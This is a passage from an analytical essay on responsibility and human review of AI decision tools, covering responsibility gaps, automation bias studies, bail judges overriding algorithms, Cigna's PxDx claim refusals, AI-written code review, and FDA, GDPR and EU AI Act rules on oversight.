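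Some philosophers doubt that the machine causes responsibility gaps. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that these gaps reduce either to the familiar problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible, depending on how one thinks of AI's agency. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, attribute the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology.

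The sepsis case partly supports them. The committee that wrote the protocol might have worked carefully, consulted widely and still overlooked beta-blockers, and then the man's family would have nobody to blame either. But many people read a written protocol and might spot the omission, while only someone who thinks to run the right test would find the model's error. Opacity therefore probably makes this kind of gap more common, even if it doesn't create a new kind.

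### Blaming the nearest person

When there is a gap in responsibility, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person had little control over the automated system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. During a partial meltdown, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* mainly blamed human error.

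Her other main case is the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. Airbus knew the sensors were faulty and had started to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had therefore not malfunctioned in any way the rules recognised, which left only the pilots to blame.

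The same thing could happen to the doctor in the sepsis case. Suppose the company's documents state that about 2 in 100 patients in the low-risk group will have sepsis and that clinicians must use their own judgement. When the man collapses, the model has performed as specified, and the only apparent mistake on file is her signature. If she had followed the written protocol, investigators would also have found its list of exclusions and noticed that one was missing.

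Automation doesn't always have this effect. In the 1980s, software errors in a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, caused six known massive overdoses. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish expects people to blame the operator when an accident gets immediate publicity and when the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. Few sepsis cases get much publicity, but a doctor with a vague doubt about a 2 per cent estimate is otherwise in much the same position as the Three Mile Island operators. Oexl's experiment with powerless intermediaries suggests that her signature may count against her even if she had no practical way to resolve the doubt.

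Elish studied how Americans perceived a few famous accidents, so her work doesn't tell us how often this happens. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. She also mentions a case in which a sign-off seems fair. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars change lanes by themselves only after the driver approved by using the turn signal. A driver can look over his shoulder before signaling, but the doctor has no equivalent way to look at the next two days of her patient's illness.

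### Trusting a system because it works

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) quotes a strict account of justification, on which an expert system, or the expert relying on it, must show why a recommendation is reasonable given the field's principles and the causes at work in it. The committee behind the sepsis protocol could explain that falling blood pressure suggests the infection is affecting the circulation, and that such patients need treatment within hours. The doctor who signs off "2 per cent" can't give a similar explanation for that figure. On a less strict view, one might defend an opaque model in the same way as some drugs, which doctors prescribe because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

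Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that opacity is less of an obstacle to knowledge than many scholars believe. They defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's results if they have good evidence that it is reliable. Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that if an AI system surpasses doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have an obligation to align their verdicts with the system's unless something outweighs that obligation, even though they often won't be able to understand the system.

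Good test results give the signer good grounds for relying on other people's work, as a trustworthy committee does for someone who follows a protocol. But she needs results for patients like the one in front of her. If the company's model is right about 97 per cent of 10,000 test patients but only 80 per cent of the 500 who take beta-blockers, that twentieth of the patients accounts for 100 of the 300 errors. A doctor who knows only the overall figure has poor grounds for trusting the model about a patient on beta-blockers, even though she has good grounds for trusting it in general.

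The example also supports the reliability view, because the testers found the weakness without anyone explaining how the model works. If a hospital publishes the two figures side by side, the doctor has a visible sign that her patient may be an exception, which is almost as useful as a missing line in a list of exclusions. She can then no longer excuse herself by pointing to the model's overall record.

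The hospital's cutoff of 5 per cent is a value judgement however reliable the model is, like the threshold for giving an anticoagulant. The people who chose that figure have to defend it, and they can't use the model's opacity as an excuse, because the cutoff didn't come from the model.

### What a signature can create

Unlike Matthias, who finds too few people responsible, Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* finds almost too many. Kiener starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the parents an answer. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this *strict moral answerability* because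 it doesn't require wrongdoing.

Everyone who helped send the man home meets both conditions. The company's engineers built the model, the testers passed it, the hospital's managers set the cutoff and the doctor signed. If a consultant would have approved the decision but nobody asked her, she is not answerable, because she contributed nothing. People who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and the family may reasonably go to them first. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is practical. The family can't question dozens of people, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out one.

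Many philosophers would not count this as responsibility, because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. On this view, which Kiener attributes to David Shoemaker among others, the driver isn't answerable for the child's death because it reflects nothing about his or her judgement. Kiener replies that his opponents then need to explain what is still missing once everyone involved has given the victims a proper answer. The man's family might still want to know why the model rated him as low risk. The doctor can tell them why she trusted it, and for Kiener that may be enough, because he doesn't equate answerability with being able to give a detailed explanation. But her answer seems inadequate unless someone from the company explains the rating.

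Signing could help with the problem of singling people out. Kiener holds that a person can take responsibility by declaring it, which allows others to hold that person answerable without injustice. He developed the idea for autonomous weapons. In a later book on the lorry driver, Kiener (2025) presents taking responsibility as a neglected *normative power*, which is a power to change what people owe one another, as promising does.

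Declaring that you accept responsibility can't make you deserve blame, although Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Suppose the doctor signs a form accepting full responsibility for sending the man home, after reading his drug chart, ordering the blood test and getting a normal result. She did nothing wrong, so she isn't to blame, whatever she signed. If she never opened the chart, she would be to blame for that even if she hadn't signed the form.

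A signature can still lead to blame indirectly. If the form states that the signer has reviewed the drug chart and she hasn't, she has also made a false statement. If signing commits her to a check she would not otherwise have had to make, she is at fault for skipping it. In both cases, she deserves blame for what she did or failed to do, and the signature matters because it changed her obligations.

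Liability works differently, because people can agree to pay for a loss that is not their fault. A man who guarantees his sister's loan has to repay it if she can't, and nobody thinks worse of him. A contract between the hospital and the company could likewise make either of them pay when the model is wrong, regardless of who was careless.

A signature can therefore make the signer answerable and, where the law allows, liable, but this is fair only if the signer had a choice. If the software won't let the doctor close the file until she clicks "I accept responsibility", her click is hardly a promise. She still owes the family an account of her part, because she sent the man home, but the click doesn't transfer the company's and the managers' obligations to her. It would be fairer for each of them to sign for what they could check. The company could sign for the test results, including those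 for patients on beta-blockers, the medical director for the cutoff and the time allowed per patient, and the doctor for having examined the man and read his chart.

### When the readable rule is the weaker one

A doctor may be able to read every word of a protocol and still be unable to check the evidence behind it. Surgeons who read "class I" in the European guideline on beta-blockers before surgery learned as little about the discredited trials behind the advice as a doctor who reads "2 per cent" learns about the AI model that produced it.

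An opaque model may also be better tested than the rule it replaces. For example, six senior doctors might have written a hospital's sepsis protocol from their own experience, without anyone measuring how well it worked. Before buying the model, the hospital might test both on last year's records, which include 200 patients with sepsis, and find that the protocol would have sent 40 of them home and the model 24. A family doctor choosing a hospital for her father would probably choose one that used the model. A hospital that kept the protocol because its doctors could read it would have to justify sending 16 more patients with sepsis home.

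But the protocol is easier to improve. Half of the 40 patients it missed were taking beta-blockers. If the committee adds an exclusion for these patients, and doctors then recognise sepsis in all 20, the amended protocol misses 20 patients, which is fewer than the model misses. A model that is more accurate than a protocol at purchase may therefore not remain so, especially if the company takes a year to release a new version.

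The hospital can also combine the model with a written rule. Of the 24 patients the model missed, 14 were taking beta-blockers. If the rule requires doctors to ignore the model for anyone on these drugs and assess the patient themselves, and they recognise 10 of the 14, the number of missed patients falls from 24 to 14. The doctor still can't read the model, but she can read the rule for when to ignore it, and she knows who wrote that rule and whom to tell if it needs another exclusion. The hospital could write the rule only because someone had counted the model's misses separately for patients on beta-blockers.

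## Do human reviewers catch the errors they sign for?

Hospitals, courts and insurers often respond to worries about a tool's mistakes by having a person approve each output. This protects patients and defendants only if the reviewer catches the mistakes without overruling too many correct outputs.

### When a second look adds errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 2 in every 100 wrong. A reviewer checks all 100, catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the 98 correct decisions. If each rejection reverses the decision, she removes 0.8 errors and adds 2.94, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 2 to about 4.1.

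She isn't obviously a bad reviewer, since she is 13 times as likely to reject an error as a correct output. But correct outputs outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so she would have to be more than 49 times as likely to reject an error. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly rejects, review reduces the number of wrong decisions when

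*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The table gives the rate of wrongful rejection above which review does more harm than good.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Limit if the tool is wrong in 2% of cases | Limit if the tool is wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 11.1% |

With the worse tool, the reviewer from the example would cut wrong decisions from 10 to 8.7. But a reviewer who wrongly rejects 3 per cent of correct outputs can't improve on the better tool, even if she catches every error. If a hospital buys a more accurate tool and keeps the same reviewers, they may therefore stop being useful. For the reviewer in the example, this happens when the tool's error rate falls below about 7 per cent.

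Her review is worthwhile even with the better tool if each error she catches does at least 3.7 times as much harm as each one she adds. It can also be worthwhile if a rejection leads to a second opinion instead of a reversal. If a colleague re-examines everything she rejects and is right nine times in ten, about 1.6 wrong decisions remain, fewer than the tool makes alone.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

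Researchers can measure how many errors clinicians catch by secretly giving them some wrong advice. Much of this work concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. Clinicians make the first when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and the second when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The paper also cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

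*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. A hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong this often, and rarer errors may be harder or easier to catch.

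Reviewers in a 2026 pilot study did only slightly better. The participants, mostly nurses, judged short written cases like those seen in primary care and accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations, according to *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. On average, they trusted the incorrect recommendations less than the correct ones. They may have had doubts and accepted the advice anyway, although the lower average could come mainly from the recommendations they rejected.

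The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images of skin. They relied little on the AI, and more on its correct advice than on its incorrect advice. A dermatologist can form her own opinion from the image, while a nurse with a few lines of text has less to check the advice against. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which seems to describe the same study, reports that incorrect advice still made participants significantly less accurate than they were without it. Correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten", which presumably refers to odds, because someone who is already right half the time can't become ten times as likely to be right.

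The quality of advice matters most for inexperienced clinicians. In a 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians made better diagnoses when they saw a language model's suggestions, but specialists did not. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Still, experience doesn't fully protect against mistakes. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, found that emergency specialists did much better on subtle cases with the AI's help, so they must have been missing a good deal without it.

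According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explaining a system's advice to reviewers does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations. A plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Some reviewers catch most errors. In a randomised trial of the language model AMIE, general cardiologists reported that 6.5 per cent of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or invented facts. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified these, and that the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists counted the hallucinations themselves, so the 6.5 per cent excludes any they missed. They often described the hallucinations as mild, and one kind, a wrong assumption about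 the patient's sex, is easy to check.

Doctors can also underuse a tool that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

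### The judges who did better than the algorithm

Bail records let researchers study how well people decide when to reject advice in real cases, but they don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by relying on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random. A lenient judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, so her cases show roughly how the low scorers whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. The researchers then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if each judge had released the same share of defendants but let the algorithm choose them. They kept the share the same because a judge may override the algorithm simply to jail fewer people, which isn't a mistake about risk. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

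On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

The successful 10 per cent had similar politics and years of experience to the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants. They were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their success seems to have come from how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information available to the first. The successful judges made better decisions than it predicted for them, so something else they knew must have helped. The others made worse decisions than it predicted for them, which suggests that the extra information misled them.

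In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. Bail judges tend to become harsher after another defendant is arrested for a violent crime, and this tendency was stronger among the less successful judges. They also set money bail more often, whereas the successful judges more often required addiction treatment or counselling. The researchers describe this evidence about the judges' reasons as only suggestive.

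Doctors may have a similar record. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues, who studied guidelines for atrial fibrillation. They found that measurable differences in how much patients benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many physicians did no better than chance. A doctor who withholds an anticoagulant because a patient falls should therefore check whether falls change the balance of benefit and harm. But Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

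### 1.2 seconds per refusal

Even a skilled reviewer can't catch errors in a file she never opens. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. PxDx checks each billed test or treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. According to documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign off on 50 refusals.

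At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 75 full-time doctors.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

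Few patients persist like this, and the company estimated in one document that only 5 per cent would appeal. If one in ten of 300,000 refusals was mistaken and 5 per cent of the patients affected appealed, Cigna would learn of 1,500 of the 30,000 mistakes.

In July 2023, Cigna (2023) complained of "media misrepresentations". In its fuller account, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology, without algorithms or AI, that it uses for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says patients have already been treated when PxDx checks their claims, and most pay nothing extra if a claim is refused. It also says that the system automatically approves 94 per cent of the claims it handles, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. Cigna denies that its medical directors have any incentive to refuse claims. ProPublica had reported that the directors receive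 monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they have handled. These scorecards could discourage them from opening files even if nobody rewards refusals.

Cigna's reply defends the software better than it defends the signatures. If the list is sound and the codes are right, a computer may be able to match them without a doctor. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and a patient who receives a signed letter may wrongly believe that a doctor considered his case. According to ProPublica, the doctors didn't look at the cases. Opacity wasn't the problem, since Cigna says the coverage policies behind the list are public.

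Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, let part of the case continue. At this early stage, judges must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The insurance plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the software.

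But Drozd found no real dispute that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, as Courthouse News reported. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions on these claims broke federal benefits law.

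By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and the parties were still gathering evidence. They proposed filing arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 on whether the case can go ahead as a class action, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The case has not gone to trial, so the allegations remain unproven.

### Twice as much code

Software companies keep detailed records of who approved what, so researchers can track what happens to review as the volume of work grows. Programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues normally review before the company merges them into its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI. In early 2025, the average active developer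 wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average had more than doubled to 44.3, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but came to approve about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may have read the code they approved without comment, but they seem unlikely to have found time to read twice as much code equally carefully. Meanwhile, automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

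The usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, though He and colleagues call it "essentially flat". The share of *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, declined slightly.

These figures are compatible with adequate review, but also with a large number of unnoticed errors, as an invented example shows.

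| Per 100 proposed changes | Before AI | With AI, if review is adequate | With AI, if errors go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Defective changes that reviewers reject | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sound changes that reviewers reject | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes merged | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Defects among them | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Defects that someone later notices and reverts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

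A manager who looks only at merges and reverts can't tell these situations apart, even though the last has six times as many defects in the merged code. Merge rates depend on how strict the reviewers are as well as how good the code is. A defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, which is less likely if fewer people have read the code. Some defects, such as security holes, may cause no trouble for years.

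He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after the company merged an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same place than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but acknowledge that merge and revert rates do not measure defects, incidents or how hard code is to maintain. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of merged changes, or by planting known errors and counting how many reviewers catch.

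The evidence on whether people review AI-written code less is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, changes from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than changes by humans, though they were also merged faster. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. A few very active contributors may therefore account for much of it.

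### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer's rejections, like departures from a rule, reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. To be right that often against a good tool, she needs *independent information*, meaning relevant facts that the tool lacks. The successful bail judges are the best evidence for this. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the case. A doctor who has only the file the model was given, and never sees the patient, will find it hard to improve on the model's answer.

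A reviewer also needs *competence* at the task. Experience helped the radiologists who received wrong suggestions, but it didn't distinguish good judges from bad ones, so an institution should measure how well its reviewers do instead of relying on seniority. Training may help too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after training in using AI, although a doctor can get more out of good advice without getting better at spotting bad advice.

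How much time a reviewer needs depends on how hard the output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more as checking it becomes harder. The allegations against Cigna and the software company's records suggest that people review less carefully when they have too much to review, but neither shows how many more errors they would have caught with more time.

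Reviewers need *authority to refuse* because the errors they notice still go through if they can't change the result or get someone else to. The Australian assessors are in this position because they aren't allowed to correct a tool that underestimates how much care older people need.

*Feedback on errors* matters because a reviewer who approves everything may hear no more complaints than one who checks carefully. Judges do not find out whether they were wrong to detain someone. This may be why the successful judges had no more experience than the others, though Angelova and colleagues did not test that explanation. Feedback can also mislead if it comes only from easy cases, as it did for the radiologists who first received ten correct suggestions.

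Finally, reviewers should face *no penalty for refusing* in good faith. Bail judges facing re-election more closely followed recommendations to detain, without reducing misconduct. However, a penalty can sometimes reduce errors. If a threat of discipline made the reviewer in the first example reject half as many outputs of both kinds, total errors would fall from 4.1 to 3.1, because most of her rejections were wrong. It would be better still to take her off the task, since approvals given out of fear don't show whether the outputs were right.

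An institution that can't meet these conditions for every output can instead review a smaller number properly. Cigna's doctors allegedly spent 100 hours on 300,000 refusals. In 83 hours, they could have spent five minutes on each of 1,000 refusals chosen at random. If 40 of those had proved wrong, the company could have estimated that about 12,000 of the 300,000 were wrong and started correcting the list. It would still have had to find and reopen the other wrongly refused claims, and it could not have stopped at 1,000 in states that require a doctor to review every refusal.

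## What does the law require of the person who signs, and of the tool's maker?

When a professional has to approve a tool's output, lawmakers may trust that approval and require less of the tool's maker. American medical-device law does this for some software. European data-protection rules depend instead on how heavily people rely on the output. From December 2026, new EU rules can hold the maker liable for a defective tool even if a doctor approved its output.

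### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, so its maker has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision-support software from this category, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's guidance, lists the four conditions that such software must meet:

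1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

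Under the fourth condition, if a doctor can check the software's recommendation, the law leaves the checking to her and the company doesn't have to satisfy the FDA first. Otherwise, the company has to meet the requirements for devices. Companies therefore have a reason to explain their tools well, but the better they do so, the more depends on whether doctors use the explanations. The condition concerns what the software is intended for, so the software doesn't become a device if a doctor approves every recommendation without reading it.

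To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that companies state which patients the tool is for, what information it needs, how they developed and tested it, and for which groups it performs poorly or is untested. The tool should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. A company may describe its method in general terms, and the FDA includes machine learning among its examples of methods. A doctor therefore may not have to follow every step of the calculation.

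A doctor needs to know more than that the model learned from a lot of data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests what to do after a mammogram. The FDA considers the program a device, even though the decision isn't urgent and the doctor has the time and training to study the evidence. This is because the company hasn't made clear what information the program takes from the patient's record, whether it was tested on separate cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A company selling an opaque model might easily supply the first two but struggle with the third.

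Another example is simpler software that ranks treatments for depression by how patients fared in published studies. It also counts as a device, because the doctor can't get the full studies or see which of them best match her patient.

### When there is no time to check

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition however well the company documents it, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's examples include an alert for sepsis and a program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The agency would not regulate a similar program that predicted only long-term risk.

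The model that gave the 68-year-old man a 2 per cent risk of sepsis would therefore almost certainly be a device, because the doctor had to decide that night whether to send him home. The paper protocol with the same blind spot would not be a device, because it isn't software. If the hospital programmed that protocol into its computers, the resulting software could be a device even though every line of it was readable.

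The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency as part of the third condition. The agency considered software more likely to replace a doctor's judgement than to support it if the software was highly automated or meant for urgent decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). In January 2026, the agency moved urgency to the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that companies still don't know when a decision counts as time-critical.

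The new position makes more sense, because urgency leaves no time to check. The FDA argues that automation bias grows when people must act fast, but its only citation is a 2004 conference paper, which is thin support for a rule that determines whether a company must satisfy the regulator.

The FDA also relaxed its approach to tools that make a single recommendation. These tools still fail the third condition, which allows a list of options but not a specific instruction. However, it now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

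For the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, a program that gives her doctor a ranked list of treatments could meet the third condition. One that recommends only an anticoagulant would benefit from the FDA's leniency if no other treatment were appropriate. But she keeps falling, and her doctor has to decide whether another treatment is appropriate. A company may avoid the device rules by assuming that none is, which is the assumption that most needs checking.

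Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient. A doctor can be negligent in using an approved device, and a patient can sue the maker of software that the FDA doesn't regulate.

The agency may eventually adopt a less rigid distinction for generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. A discussion paper it published in August 2026 ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm an error would do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper suggests there may be a continuum between informing people and directing them. For example, the sepsis model's prediction comes close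 to an instruction once the hospital attaches a cutoff to it.

### When the score is the decision

A German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it treated the details and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

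Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

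SCHUFA's argument would have left OQ without that information. If only the bank made a decision, the agency didn't have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by treating the score as the decision.

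The judges reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation, and that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. They concluded that the score significantly affected OQ because the German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if others "draw strongly" on it. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

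SCHUFA can still legally produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applies. The German court doubted whether the national law on scoring was enough for an exception to apply, because that law regulated how people use scores and not how agencies produce them.

### What a nominal signature is worth

After this judgment, a bank employee's signature on a refusal doesn't by itself exempt the scoring company from Article 22. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 applicants have low scores and loan officers refuse 980 of them. An officer signs each refusal, but a court could well find from these figures that the officers draw strongly on the score.

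It might be wrong about the officers, though. They may have read every file and mostly agreed with the score. To find out, the bank could give them 200 of the same files without the scores. If they refuse 195, the score changes little. If they refuse only 110, the score accounts for many of the refusals, and the signatures don't show that. The German court's finding was about how often a low score led to refusal, which doesn't show whether the officers agreed with the score or just followed it.

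If the same reasoning applies in medicine, a hospital whose doctors send home nearly everyone the model rates as low risk may already be making automated decisions. It would face stricter limits than a bank because Article 22 gives health data extra protection. The hospital would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Its decisions would be much less likely to count as automated if doctors examined each patient and often disagreed with the model.

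The FDA asks whether software is designed so that a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations, while the European judges in SCHUFA looked at what people do with the result. If a tool came with excellent documentation that no doctor read, the FDA might not regulate the tool, but a European court might still conclude that it was making the decisions.

The European position could change. One of the GDPR amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would mean Article 22 was no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise among national governments appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament can't begin until its members agree on theirs, according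 to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Designing for oversight

The EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

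Article 14 gives the company that builds a system duties to the person who will sign. If the sepsis model were covered, a screen showing only "2 per cent" and an "accept" button would be hard to defend. But knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it, and even a well-designed screen won't help a doctor who has four minutes per patient. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose competent, trained people for oversight and give them authority and support, which addresses several of the conditions for useful review.

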